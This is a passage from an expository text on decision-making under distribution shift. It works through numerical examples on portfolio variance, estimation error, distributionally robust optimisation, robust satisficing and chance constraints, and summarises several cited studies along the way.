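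With a single risky holding, the robust rule has the same effect as higher risk aversion. Raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 8 gives the same quarter holding as the robust rule, so we couldn't tell a robust investor from a more risk-averse one by their decisions. This is no longer true when the investor has to choose between risky holdings.

### Guarding against the wrong shift

Suppose an investor must divide all their money between a utilities fund and a mining fund. The funds have the same average return and are uncorrelated, and their monthly standard deviations are 1 and 2 percentage points. With a share $w$ in utilities, the variance of the portfolio is

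$$w^2+4(1-w)^2.$$

The variance is smallest at $w=0.8$, where it equals 0.80. Every split has the same average return, so any positive penalty on variance leads to this split. An investor therefore can't imitate a robust rule here by becoming more risk-averse.

If the standard deviation of the utilities fund then rises to 3, the variance of the portfolio becomes $0.64\times 9+0.04\times 4=5.92$. Putting everything in the mining fund would give a lower variance of 4. An investor who had prepared for exactly this change would have put 4/13 (about 0.31) of the money in utilities. That portfolio's variance would be 2.77 after the change, less than half of 5.92. Without the change it would be 2.01, two and a half times the minimum possible in that case.

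Suppose instead that the mining fund changes, and its standard deviation rises from 2 to 4. The investor who prepared for trouble in utilities has a variance of 7.76, because that preparation moved most of the money into mining. The investor who did not prepare for any shift has a variance of 1.28.

An investor could prepare for more than one possibility. The table gives the variance under several plans, with the share in utilities in brackets.

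| Plan | No change | Utilities rise to 3 | Mining rises to 4 | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance on past data (0.80) | 0.80 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 6.40 |
| Prepared for utilities to rise (0.31) | 2.01 | 2.77 | 7.76 | 8.52 |
| Prepared for either to rise, but not both (0.55) | 1.11 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 5.96 |
| Prepared for both to rise (0.64) | 0.93 | 4.20 | 2.48 | 5.76 |
| Equal split, using no data (0.50) | 1.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 6.25 |

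To guard against a rise in either fund's variance, the investor sets $9w^2+4(1-w)^2$ equal to $w^2+16(1-w)^2$, because moving $w$ from that point makes one of the two cases worse. This plan caps the variance at 3.54 if only one fund changes, but leaves it 0.31 above its minimum if neither does. That is a much better tradeoff than the plan for utilities alone, unless the investor is nearly sure which fund will change.

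A more severe scenario also doesn't always require a bigger change of plan. Preparing for both funds to become noisier lowers the share in utilities from 0.80 to only 0.64, while preparing for just utilities to become noisier lowers it to 0.31, because the split depends on the *relative* variances. If both variances quadrupled, the best share in utilities would still be 0.80, and the only useful response would be to hold less of both funds and more cash.

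### When correlations change

Take two funds with a variance of 1 each and an equal split between them. If their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the portfolio is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14+2\cdot\tfrac14\rho=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

At a correlation of −0.8, losses in one fund mostly coincide with gains in the other, and the portfolio's variance is 0.1. At a correlation of 0.8, the portfolio's variance is 0.9, nine times as large, although each fund's own variance is unchanged.

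By symmetry, the equal split minimises variance at both correlations. A fully invested investor who cares only about variance therefore has zero regret after the shift, even though the spread of their returns has tripled. They would have chosen the same split if they had used a robust rule or foreseen the shift.

It would have changed how much the investor borrowed. An investor who can choose the total amount would hold ten times as much of the negatively correlated pair as of a single fund with the same average return, because the pair has a tenth of the variance. If the correlation then changes from −0.8 to 0.8, the earlier formula applies with $k=9$, and the score falls from $V$ to $-7V$. An investor who had sized the position for a correlation of 0.8 would hold a ninth as much, and would score $0.21V$ if the correlation stayed at −0.8 and $0.11V$ if it changed to 0.8.

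So most of the damage from the hedge comes from the borrowing it appears to justify. A limit on total exposure restricts that borrowing directly and requires no forecast of the correlation, though it has the same kind of drawback as the quarter holding above.

### Estimation error and shift

So far, we have assumed that the investors know the true averages and variances of the training period. In practice they estimate them. A bad estimate can look much like a change in the market, but more data corrects only the estimate.

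The single share index shows the difference exactly. Suppose that the investor knows $\sigma^2$ but estimates $\mu$ from $n$ years of independent returns. The estimate is right on average and has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the holding is right on average too, with variance $1/(\gamma^2\sigma^2 n)$. Putting this into the score gives an expected value of

$$V(2-k)-\frac{k}{2\gamma n}.$$

The first term is the score from before, and the second is how much estimation lowers it. With ten years of data and no shift, estimation lowers the expected score by 2.5 points, from 4 per cent to 1.5. With 100 years, it lowers the score by only 0.25 points. If the variance quadruples, the expected score is minus 18 per cent with ten years of data, minus 9 with 100 and minus 8 with unlimited data, where the loss is due entirely to the shift.

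With $N$ assets whose variances and correlations are known, the cost of estimating the averages is $N$ times as large. The errors also concentrate where they do most harm to the holdings. Suppose two funds each have a standard deviation of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.95. With $\gamma=2$, the difference between the two holdings is

$$x_1-x_2=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\gamma\sigma^2(1-\rho)}=250\,(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

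A gap of one percentage point between two funds' average returns justifies holdings that differ by 2.5 times the investor's wealth. But an estimate of that gap from ten years of data has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Even if the funds had identical prospects, the estimate would routinely appear to justify a large bet on one and a large bet against the other.

There is a version of the mean-variance objective that targets estimation error specifically. Cakmak, Wu and Zhou (2020), in *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, study a method that treats the unknown parameter $\theta$ as random, with the probabilities that the data support, and minimises

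$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(x;\theta)\big]+a\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[H(x;\theta)\big],$$

where $H(x;\theta)$ is the expected loss if $\theta$ is the true parameter. The variance here measures disagreement between plausible models, while ordinary outcome risk is averaged away inside $H$. Cakmak and colleagues recount an earlier proof that the objective converges to the true expected loss as the data grow, because the plausible parameters close in on the right one.

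For the share index, adding a penalty of this kind to the usual one, with the same weight, multiplies the holding by $1/(1+1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of years of data. An investor who would otherwise hold 100 per cent of their wealth in the index would hold 91 per cent with ten years of data and 99 per cent with 100 years. This is a sensible correction for a noisy estimate, but it shrinks as the record lengthens and is far too small for a quadrupled variance, which would call for a holding of 25 per cent.

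Costa and Iyengar (2022), in *Distributionally Robust End-to-End Portfolio Construction*, describe the error of a return forecast as a combination of random noise and model risk, which can't easily be separated in past errors. They argue that the usual procedure of predicting returns and then optimising the portfolio works well only if market conditions are stationary and data are plentiful. Their system feeds past forecast errors into the portfolio choice and takes the worst case over reweightings of those errors. It learns from data the weight given to risk and the radius, which limits how far the reweightings can depart from the original weights.

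If the record includes a period when conditions changed, the system can reweight the large errors from that period. But Costa and Iyengar assume that the errors are independent draws from a single distribution, and reweighting can't produce an error larger than any on record. Their method is therefore better suited to handling an imperfect model in a familiar market than to handling an unfamiliar market.

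### Optimised portfolios against an equal split

The best-known test of mean-variance portfolios compares them with an equal split across all $N$ assets ($1/N$). The equal split uses no estimates, so it has no estimation error. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) evaluated 14 portfolio models, several of them designed to reduce estimation error, on seven datasets. They compared the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation), certainty equivalent and turnover. No model was consistently better than the equal split on any of these measures.

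DeMiguel and colleagues attribute this to estimation error. Using parameters calibrated to the US stock market, they calculated that the mean-variance portfolio and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Doubling the number of assets doubles the data needed, as expected if the loss from estimation error is proportional to $N/n$.

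The calculation supports their diagnosis because it assumes the market doesn't change, so estimation error alone can explain the result. The market may still have changed in the real datasets, though. Collecting 3,000 months of data would also take 250 years, and nobody would expect a stock market's parameters to stay the same for that long. An investor who waited would reduce estimation error but face distribution shift instead.

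The original study's data ended in 2004. Gelmini and Uberti repeated the study in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (2024), using six datasets that run to mid-2023 and include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Each month they estimated every model on the previous 120 months of data, held each resulting portfolio for one month, and deducted trading costs of 0.5 per cent of the amount traded.

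Again no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset, but individual wins were more common. Gelmini and Uberti counted 19 cases in which a strategy had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split, against 5 in the original study. For the certainty equivalent, they counted 12 against 2. Some of these wins are probably luck. The 19 come from 72 comparisons at the 10 per cent significance level, which would produce about seven wins by chance if the strategies were no better. Twelve of the 19 also come from two closely related datasets of US shares sorted by company size and value.

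Gelmini and Uberti think the extra wins are probably due to higher volatility in recent decades. DeMiguel and colleagues had predicted something similar, because more volatility specific to individual assets gives an optimiser more scope to improve the portfolio. The explanation is plausible, but Gelmini and Uberti's study doesn't report calm and turbulent months separately, so we can't tell from it whether optimised portfolios did better because of the crises. Its results do count against the idea that a noisier market necessarily favours the simplest rule.

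Another of their experiments helps separate estimation error from shift. Instead of dropping old months, they let the estimation window grow to include all past data. The longer window should help if the market changes little, because the estimates become more precise, and hurt if it changes a lot, because old months reflect conditions that no longer hold. The monthly Sharpe ratios below all cover the same test months.

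| Dataset | Equal split | Mean-variance, last 10 years | Mean-variance, all past data | No short sales, last 10 years | No short sales, all past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.258 |
| US industries | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.395 | 0.138 | 0.185 |
| Country indices | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| US market and two factor portfolios | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
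| US size and value portfolios | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.374 | 0.219 | 0.168 |
| The same with three more factor portfolios | 0.194 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.217 | 0.169 |

Adding old data raised the Sharpe ratio of the unrestricted mean-variance portfolio in five of the six datasets, so estimation error was clearly a bigger problem for this portfolio than outdated data. The largest improvement was in US industries, where the ten-year window had led to trades averaging 154 times the value of the portfolio at each rebalancing. Using all past data reduced that to 34 times, which is still impractical.

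The pattern is different for portfolios that can't sell short, or bet against an asset. The ban prevents the extreme opposite bets described above, so it already removes much of the damage from estimation error. Adding old data lowered these portfolios' Sharpe ratio in four of the six datasets, though only slightly in one. This is consistent with stale data starting to matter once estimation error is under control. However, Gelmini and Uberti don't test the differences between windows for significance, so some could be due to chance.

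They also tested a rule that gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's risk. In the two-fund example, it puts two thirds of the money in utilities. The variance is then 0.89 with no change, 4.44 if utilities become noisier and 2.22 if mining does. On the ten-year window, this rule had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split in three datasets, more than any other strategy did, but the gains were small. In US industries, for instance, its ratio was 0.231, against 0.221 for the equal split.

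### Pessimism about average returns can add variance

Average returns are harder to estimate than variances, and many robust portfolio methods focus on protecting against errors in the estimated average. These methods aren't designed for a change in the noise, but they can still increase or reduce the spread of outcomes.

Mou, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Robust exploratory mean-variance problem with drift uncertainty*, consider an investor who trades continuously, wants a given average gain by the end of the year, and tries to minimise the variance of final wealth. The investor doesn't know the true Sharpe ratio $s$ and trades as if it were $a$. Mou and colleagues show that the robust choice is to use the smallest plausible Sharpe ratio. If the investor adjusts the strategy so that it still reaches the target gain $g$ on average, the variance over one year with one risky asset is

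$$g^2\,\frac{e^{a^2}-1}{(e^{as}-1)^2},$$

which is lowest when $a=s$. Suppose that the true ratio is 0.5, so the lowest possible variance is $3.52g^2$. An investor who believes it is 0.8 and cautiously uses 0.2 instead reduces the variance very slightly, from $3.71g^2$ to $3.69g^2$. But an investor who believes it is 0.4 is already too pessimistic. Using 0.2 takes them further from the truth and raises the variance from $3.54g^2$ to $3.69g^2$.

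Caution adds variance because the investor keeps the same target. The holding is proportional to $a$ times the distance between current wealth and an aim somewhat above the target, so the investor sells as wealth rises. A smaller $a$ requires a more distant aim to earn the same average gain. The investor then starts with nearly the same holding but cuts it back less after good returns.

The harm is limited, though, because the variance rises only to $4g^2$, about 14 per cent above the minimum, as $a$ falls towards zero. Overconfidence can raise the variance without limit, and an investor who used 1.5 would have a variance of $6.80g^2$. Investors who don't know which way their estimate is wrong therefore have some reason to prefer a lower one.

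That reason is stronger if the investor is also experimenting. Mou and colleagues mainly study a reinforcement-learning version, in which the investor chooses each holding partly at random to learn from the results. This randomness adds to the variance, and adds more when the assumed Sharpe ratio is high. Even an investor who knew the true ratio would then minimise variance by acting as if it were lower, somewhere between half its true value and its true value.

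In one simulation with four assets, the true Sharpe ratio of each was 0.4. The investor believed it was 0.5, and the robust version used 0.25, which was further from the truth but reduced the variance from 3.503 to 2.980. In a wider set of 22 simulation settings, including some where the investor started out too pessimistic, the robust version had the lower variance in all but one, where the difference was only 0.001.

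The strategy performed less well on real data. Mou and colleagues tried it separately on the S&P 500 and the Shanghai Composite, using seven years of data for training, three more for validation and three later years for testing. The robust versions multiplied the estimated Sharpe ratio by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. Initial wealth was 1 and the target was 1.2.

| Multiplier | S&P 500: average final wealth | S&P 500: variance | Shanghai: average final wealth | Shanghai: variance |
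|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not robust) | 1.301 | 0.0034 | 0.966 | 0.0172 |
| 0.8 | 1.252 | 0.0045 | 0.973 | 0.0104 |
| 0.6 | 1.193 | 0.0052 | 0.977 | 0.0066 |
| 0.4 | 1.126 | 0.0043 | 0.987 | 0.0030 |

More caution reduced both losses and variance in Shanghai, where the market was falling. In the rising United States market, however, every robust version earned less and had a higher variance. This is again probably because the strategy sells as wealth approaches its target, which the less cautious investor reached sooner.

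The averages also missed the target of 1.2 by a wide margin in most cases, so the formula's assumption that the investor still reaches the target on average failed in the test period. The tests use many one-year windows, but these overlap and cover only one rising market and one falling market. That is enough to show that robustness to the average return can backfire on real prices, but not to estimate how often it does.

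### Using past crises to prepare for new ones

Another approach is to give the optimiser a description of a bad day. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, tested this with portfolios of 23 large US companies. Their baseline was already strongly risk-averse, since it minimised the average daily loss plus ten times the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent of days. The experiments therefore test whether robustness adds anything to risk aversion.

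The method penalises portfolios that are sensitive to small changes in returns on a list of historically bad days. The sensitivity on an ordinary day is $\lVert w\rVert$, the length of the vector of portfolio weights $w$. On a day whose loss is in the CVaR tail, it is $1+10/0.05=201$ times as large. The optimiser can reduce the penalty by spreading the money more evenly, which shortens $w$, or by choosing a portfolio that loses less on the listed days.

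Fonseca and Junca compared this with two versions of Wasserstein DRO. A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains the distributions that result from moving the recorded returns by a limited distance. Moving returns, unlike reweighting them, can produce losses larger than any on record. One version limits the average distance moved, and the other limits the root mean square distance.

With the average distance, robustness amounts to adding a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert$ to the objective. This norm is 1 for a portfolio with everything in one share and reaches its minimum, 0.21, for an equal split across 23 shares. As the radius grows, the robust portfolio therefore approaches the equal split. An investor who trusted the data very little would choose the equal split, which gives another way to understand why it is so hard to beat.

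In the first experiment, Fonseca and Junca took the bad days from 2020, trained the portfolios on 2021, and tested them on 2022, when war in Ukraine unsettled markets. The longest list of bad days contained the 26 on which the S&P 500 fell by at least 2 per cent. They plotted average cost against tail risk for many strengths of the penalty. Every scenario-based version improved on the baseline and on the Wasserstein portfolios with average distance. The best one, which used all 26 days and summed their sensitivities, matched or beat the Wasserstein portfolios with root-mean-square distance.

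The second experiment used bad days chosen to be uninformative. They came from 2006, a calm year in which the index never fell by 2 per cent in a day. Training used data from 2007 and testing used data from 2008. This time the Wasserstein portfolios with root-mean-square distance were clearly the best. The scenario-based portfolios still improved on the baseline, and usually on the other Wasserstein version, but the mild losses of 2006 contained too little information about the crash.

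These results only partly fit the two-fund example. Information about the right kind of shift helped more than information about the wrong kind. But preparing for 2006 did no harm compared with the baseline, whereas preparing for trouble in utilities was very harmful when mining changed. This is probably because the penalty on a listed day still favours spreading money across shares, which helps against many shifts, while the plan for utilities moved money towards one fund.

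Both experiments are lenient tests of the robust methods. Each curve shows test-year results for a range of penalties or radii, but an investor at the start of 2008 wouldn't have known which setting would be best. The 23 companies in the first experiment were also among the largest in 2022, the test year, so an investor choosing shares in 2021 might have had a different list. Some settings would have reduced both cost and tail risk in two bad years, but the curves don't show that an investor could have picked one of them from the data available at the time.

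## Robust optimisation: choosing the set of distributions and its size

The type of ambiguity set determines which changes in the distribution a robust rule guards against, and the radius determines how large a change it allows for. Both are difficult to choose for noise shifts, because the sets that are easiest to build from data often leave out larger disturbances, and the sets that include them usually include many other changes too.

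Robust optimisation chooses a decision as if an opponent will see it and then pick the worst distribution in the set. The types of set differ in what this opponent may change.

### Moments, frequencies and distances

A *moment set* contains every distribution with a given average, or a given average and covariance. Suppose the courier firm knows only that trips on route A average 34 minutes, and worries about trips of 106 minutes or more, like those in the express-lane example. An opponent who has to keep the average at 34 can make up to 34/106 of trips, or 32 per cent, this long by having the rest take no time at all. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of moment sets, which include implausible distributions because very different distributions can share the same moments. If the firm adds that no trip takes less than 26 minutes, the limit falls to 10 per cent, and the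 worst case is the express-lane distribution itself.

Divergence sets usually restrict the opponent to changing the frequencies of recorded trips, so the chance of a 106-minute trip stays at zero. Some divergences also permit new outcomes. With a *total variation* radius of 0.02, the opponent may move 2 per cent of the probability to any outcome that the firm lists as possible. A *likelihood set*, which reverses the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also permits new outcomes. It contains the distributions under which the recorded data would have been reasonably likely. If route B's log has 100 trips and no bridge closures, a set that requires at least 5 per cent of the maximum likelihood includes closure rates of up to 3 per cent, provided the firm has listed a closure as a possible outcome.

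A *Wasserstein set* limits the average distance the opponent may move the recorded outcomes. Moving a slow trip on route A from 70 minutes to 106 is a distance of 36 minutes, so with a radius of one minute the opponent can do this to one trip in 36.

| What the firm assumes about route A | Highest chance of a trip of 106 minutes or more |
|---|---|
| Only the frequencies of logged trips can change | 0 |
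| The average is 34 minutes | 32% |
| The average is 34 minutes and no trip takes less than 26 | 10% |
| The average is 34 minutes and the standard deviation is 12 | 2.7% |
| Total variation of at most 0.02 from the log | 2% |
| Trips move by at most one minute on average | 2.8% |

### Moving a single record

Suppose that route B's log had just one trip, of 36 minutes. Reweighting a single trip changes nothing. With a Wasserstein radius of two minutes, however, the opponent can make every trip take 38 minutes, or make one trip in 27 take the 90-minute detour and leave the rest at 36. The average is 38 minutes either way, so the difference matters only to a firm that cares about more than the average. If a firm promises delivery within an hour, for example, the opponent can make it miss that promise on almost one trip in twelve by stretching those trips to just over an hour.

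A Wasserstein set can also handle the forecast that always missed by exactly one unit, where no reweighting could represent a doubling of the noise, but the measure of distance has to suit the loss. If the radius limits the *average* distance, the worst average squared error is infinite, because a tiny share of the errors can move arbitrarily far. If it limits the *root mean square* distance to $r$, the worst average squared error is $(1+r)^2$. At $r=1$ this is 4, the same as the loss after the noise doubles.

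Moment sets can also include larger noise. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version in which the covariance may be up to $\gamma$ times its estimate, so the variance of any weighted sum of the disturbances may grow by a factor of up to $\gamma$. The table gives the smallest set of each kind that contains a given shift. The noise is normal except in the last row, and distances are in standard deviations of a single disturbance.

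| Noise shift | Smallest $\gamma$ | Smallest Wasserstein radius (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale grows by 20 per cent | 1.44 | 0.20 |
| Scale doubles | 4 | 1.00 |
| Two independent disturbances come to coincide | 2 | 1.08 |
| The correlation of two disturbances goes from −0.8 to 0.8 | 9 | 1.26 |
| Route A's slow trips become rarer but longer, with the same standard deviation | 1 | 1.18 |

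Every shift in the table has a finite Wasserstein radius, whereas not all of them had a finite radius with the divergence sets. But a Wasserstein set of radius 1 also includes distributions where the forecast is wrong by one standard deviation on average and the noise is unchanged. A moment set with a fixed average excludes these distributions, so it is more precise for someone who trusts the average and doubts only the noise.

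### A robust rule that changes nothing

A large set of distributions doesn't guarantee a different decision. Suppose a newsvendor's demand is normally distributed with a mean of 50 papers and a standard deviation of 2. Each unsold paper costs 1, and each paper short of demand costs 3. An order of 51.3 papers minimises the expected cost.

If the opponent can move demand by an average distance of $r$, it can add $3r$ to the expected cost of every order by raising a few days' demand far above any order. The ranking of orders stays the same, so the robust newsvendor still buys 51.3 papers whatever the value of $r$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes this degenerate case, which an earlier paper had identified.

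A newsvendor who trusts the average but thinks the standard deviation could reach 4 can use a moment set instead. A closed form for the worst-case cost follows from Scarf's 1958 analysis, and the order that minimises it is 52.3.

| Order | Cost if the standard deviation stays at 2 | Cost if it doubles to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 51.3 (ERM, or DRO with average distance) | 2.54 | 5.39 |
| 52.3 (DRO with known average, standard deviation up to 4) | 2.80 | 5.11 |
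| Lowest attainable | 2.54 | 5.08 |

Most of the extra cost after the noise doubles is unavoidable. Each order's cost rises by more than 2, while the regret is 0.31 for the ordinary order and about 0.02 for the robust one. Someone looking only at costs would see that both rules did badly and might miss that the robust one was nearly optimal.

### Why the radius shouldn't shrink

The radius of the small divergence sets discussed earlier covered sampling error and shrank as records accumulated. Li and colleagues point out that most guarantees for DRO, including those for Wasserstein sets, depend on such a radius. They conclude that this makes DRO a remedy for overfitting, not for substantial shifts.

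Suppose the firm sets the radius for trip times on a route at 2.4 minutes when it has 100 trips on record, and shrinks it in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 trips the radius is 0.24 minutes. If the standard deviation of trip times then doubles from 12 to 24 minutes, the new distribution is about 12 minutes from the old one in root mean square distance, however many old trips the firm has logged.

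How fast the radius shrinks depends on the number of uncertain quantities. In the older theory that Li and colleagues recount, the radius for $d$ quantities and $n$ records falls as $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2. With ten quantities, going from 100 records to 10,000 cuts the radius by only 37 per cent. A radius this large might cover a real shift, but only by accident, because the theory needed a large margin for sampling error. Later results for linear models and some other cases permit a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which removes most of that accidental protection.

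The firm can choose a radius for lasting shift by looking at records from other periods or places, considering what could go wrong, or deciding how much loss it can tolerate.

### Three bounds on regret

*Robust satisficing* starts from tolerable loss. The user names a target $\tau$, somewhat above the lowest average loss attainable in training, and the method looks for the decision whose loss rises most slowly above that target as the distribution moves away. Formally, it finds the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

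$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(h;Z)]\le\tau+k\,d(P,Q)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q,$$

where $d(P,Q)$ is the Wasserstein distance with average movement. The number $k$ is the decision's *fragility*. There is no radius, and no distribution is out of bounds, but the guarantee weakens with distance.

Li and colleagues derive bounds on regret under the target distribution for this method, for DRO and for ERM. Here $J_P$ and $J_Q$ are the lowest losses attainable in training and deployment, and $L$ is the steepest rate at which any decision's loss can change as the outcome changes. With unlimited data, the bounds are as follows.

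| Method | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,d(P,Q)+(J_P-J_Q)$ |
| DRO | $L\max\{d(P,Q)-r,\,0\}+\Lambda(r)+(J_P-J_Q)$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k\,d(P,Q)+\varepsilon+(J_P-J_Q)$ |

Moving from $P$ to $Q$ can raise a decision's loss by at most $L\,d(P,Q)$. The ERM decision has loss $J_P$ under $P$, so its loss under $Q$ is at most $J_P+L\,d(P,Q)$. Subtracting $J_Q$ gives ERM's regret bound.

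With DRO, only the part of the shift beyond the radius counts at the rate $L$, because the decision is already chosen for the worst case within the set. In exchange, DRO adds a penalty $\Lambda(r)$ that grows with the radius. This penalty is the worst-case expected loss over the set minus the average training loss, both evaluated at the decision that is best in training.

For satisficing, the whole distance counts, but it is multiplied by $k$, which is at most $L$. The penalty $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the target $\tau$ and the lowest training loss. A higher target reduces $k$ and increases $\varepsilon$.

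The term $J_P-J_Q$ is the same in all three bounds. It is usually negative after an increase in noise, because even the best decision does worse. With finite data, each bound also has a term for estimation error that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of uncertain quantities. An earlier bound for satisficing lacked this property.

These are upper bounds, so a method with a lower bound can still have higher regret. For the newsvendor whose noise doubles, the ERM bound is 2.2 but the actual regret is 0.31. DRO's penalty can also cancel its saving, because $\Lambda(r)$ can be as large as $Lr$. DRO's bound is then no better than ERM's at any radius. This happens for the newsvendor, as expected when both methods choose the same order.

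Li and colleagues give an easily computed example with a single training point, $z=1$. The loss is $|1-xz|$, and the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1. ERM and DRO at any radius below 1 both pick $x=1$, which has zero training loss. Satisficing with $\varepsilon=0.6$ picks $x=0.4$. The table compares the losses at several deployment values of $z$, with a DRO radius of 0.5. The bounds here are on the loss itself.

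| $z$ in deployment | Loss, ERM and DRO | Loss, satisficing | Bound, ERM | Bound, DRO | Bound, satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Satisficing has the highest bound and the lowest loss at $z=1.5$, but the highest loss at $z=0.5$. These shifts are the same size in opposite directions, so distance alone can't distinguish them.

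### Knowing the size or the direction

Li and colleagues therefore compare the methods when the user knows something about the shift. In the first case, the user knows its size but not its direction. DRO can use that size as its radius, which removes the distance term. For satisficing, they set the target to the worst loss the ERM decision could suffer from a shift of that size. The two penalties then become nearly equal as the amount of data grows, but satisficing keeps its distance term, so the comparison favours DRO.

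If the user knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, satisficing has the smaller penalty, because its target depends on the loss at the guessed distribution, while DRO's penalty depends on the worst distribution at that distance. Satisficing also has the smaller distance term if the guessed distance is at most $1-k/L$ times the true one. When the fragility is half its maximum, this means a guess of at most half the true distance. If the guess is right or too high, DRO's distance term disappears and either method can do better overall. DRO does better if the known direction is the worst one, unless the guess is far too low.

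The test problem was a newsvendor with two products, each with an average demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. A shortage cost 3 per unit for the first product and 5 for the second, and the two orders together couldn't exceed 105. Unrestricted Wasserstein DRO would have left the orders unchanged, so the set of distributions allowed only changes in average demand.

When the size of the shift was known and its direction was varied at random 500 times, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing. Satisficing did worse than ERM overall and deteriorated as the shift grew. DRO tended to improve on ERM for larger shifts, but not in every direction. It protected the second product, where shortages cost more, and this was a mistake when demand for the first product rose.

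The same asymmetry was the main factor when the direction of the shift was known. The true shift was 16 units, and guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was far too low, both methods could improve on ERM, and satisficing could beat DRO. When demand rose mainly for the first product, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess increased, while DRO stayed close to ERM until the guess was much too high. Satisficing therefore had an advantage under low guesses only when it also protected the right product.

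A second test involved ten stores that order stock before demand is known and can afterwards move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand rose in a known direction, by a total distance of 4. When the guessed distance was too small, both robust methods generally had lower costs than ERM, and satisficing had the lowest when the guess was much too small.

When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of early stock. At 5 per unit, DRO filled the stores quickly, and raising the guess further added stock without preventing any more emergency orders. DRO then cost substantially more than ERM. At 20 per unit, DRO added less stock and could outperform satisficing, which kept adding stock steadily. In the most expensive 5 per cent of cases, satisficing was usually cheaper at all three prices tested.

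Both experiments changed average demand and kept its covariance fixed, so they don't test a change in noise. The one-product calculation above suggests that a change in noise alone may matter less. When the noise doubled, the best order rose by 1.3 papers, and keeping the old order cost 0.31. If average demand had instead risen by 4 units, the best order would have risen by 4 papers, and keeping the old order would have cost about 5.8.

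### The first small step is cheap

The amount of robustness matters as well as the kind. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) show that a small amount of robustness in DRO with a divergence penalty reduces the variance of the reward on new data by much more than it changes the average. For small amounts of robustness, this form of DRO behaves like a variance penalty.

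The ordinary decision already maximises the average reward, and the reward curve is flat near its maximum. If robustness moves the decision by a small step $\delta$, the average reward therefore falls in proportion to $\delta^2$. The variance is generally not at its minimum at the ordinary decision, so it changes in proportion to $\delta$.

For example, if a farm that plants $x$ hectares has an average profit of $10-(x-1)^2$ with a standard deviation of $2x$, it plants 1 hectare without a penalty. A variance penalty of 0.025 reduces this to 0.91 hectares, which lowers the variance by 17 per cent and the average profit by 0.08 per cent. With double the penalty, the variance is 31 per cent lower than with no penalty and the average profit 0.28 per cent lower, so the loss of profit more than triples while the reduction in variance less than doubles.

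Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern in two applications, using bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random from the original one. In a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data, every degree of robustness lowered expected utility, but one setting lowered it by only 0.07 per cent while cutting the variance by 42 per cent. In a model for classifying breast tumours, a moderate setting raised the average reward by 1.1 per cent and cut its variance by 33 per cent. They show that such gains in the average are small and vanish as the data grow.

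Their analysis assumes that new data come from the training distribution. Still, reducing variance helps more if the noise later increases. If the noise on the farm doubled in scale, the variance would quadruple under every plan, and the smaller penalty would avoid 2.8 units of variance instead of 0.7. However, the best penalty for the new conditions would be larger.

### Limits on the chance of failure

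Some decisions must meet a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability of failure. A robust version requires the limit to hold for every distribution in the set. Yang, Jiang and Lyu (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs*, tested such rules under a true noise shift. Their simulated planner ships goods to 50 or 100 demand centres and fails if any centre runs short. The limit on the probability of failure was 10 per cent.

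They trained each rule on 50 or 100 records and then increased the standard deviation of unexplained demand by 25 or 50 per cent, without changing average demand in any context. The ordinary rule applied the limit to the recorded data, and the robust rule applied it to a Wasserstein set around them. A second robust rule gave priority to records from similar conditions. The table shows average failure rates, with the share of training runs that reliably met the limit in brackets.

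| Change after training | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Robust rule using similar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% (24%) | 7% (74%) | 15% (60%) |
| Noise grows by 25 per cent | 45% (3%) | 15% (50%) | 26% (28%) |
| Noise grows by 50 per cent | 58% (0%) | 27% (21%) | 39% (4%) |
| Average demand and its spread grow by 20 per cent | 78% (0%) | 40% (16%) | 55% (2%) |
| Correlation of the noise rises to 0.9 | 12% (55%) | 3% (94%) | 6% (78%) |

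The robust rule failed far less often than the ordinary one after every change, but its shipping costs were 20 to 23 per cent higher. With 50 per cent more noise, it still failed nearly three times as often as the limit allowed. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the distribution that produced the data, but it doesn't extend to a change this large.

Fewer days have at least one shortage when shortages occur together, which explains the last row. The same happens with the courier firm's two vans. At least one van is late on 19 days in 100 when their delays are independent, but on only 10 when the delays coincide, even though both vans are then late together more often. A change in correlation can therefore make failure less likely under one definition and more likely under another.

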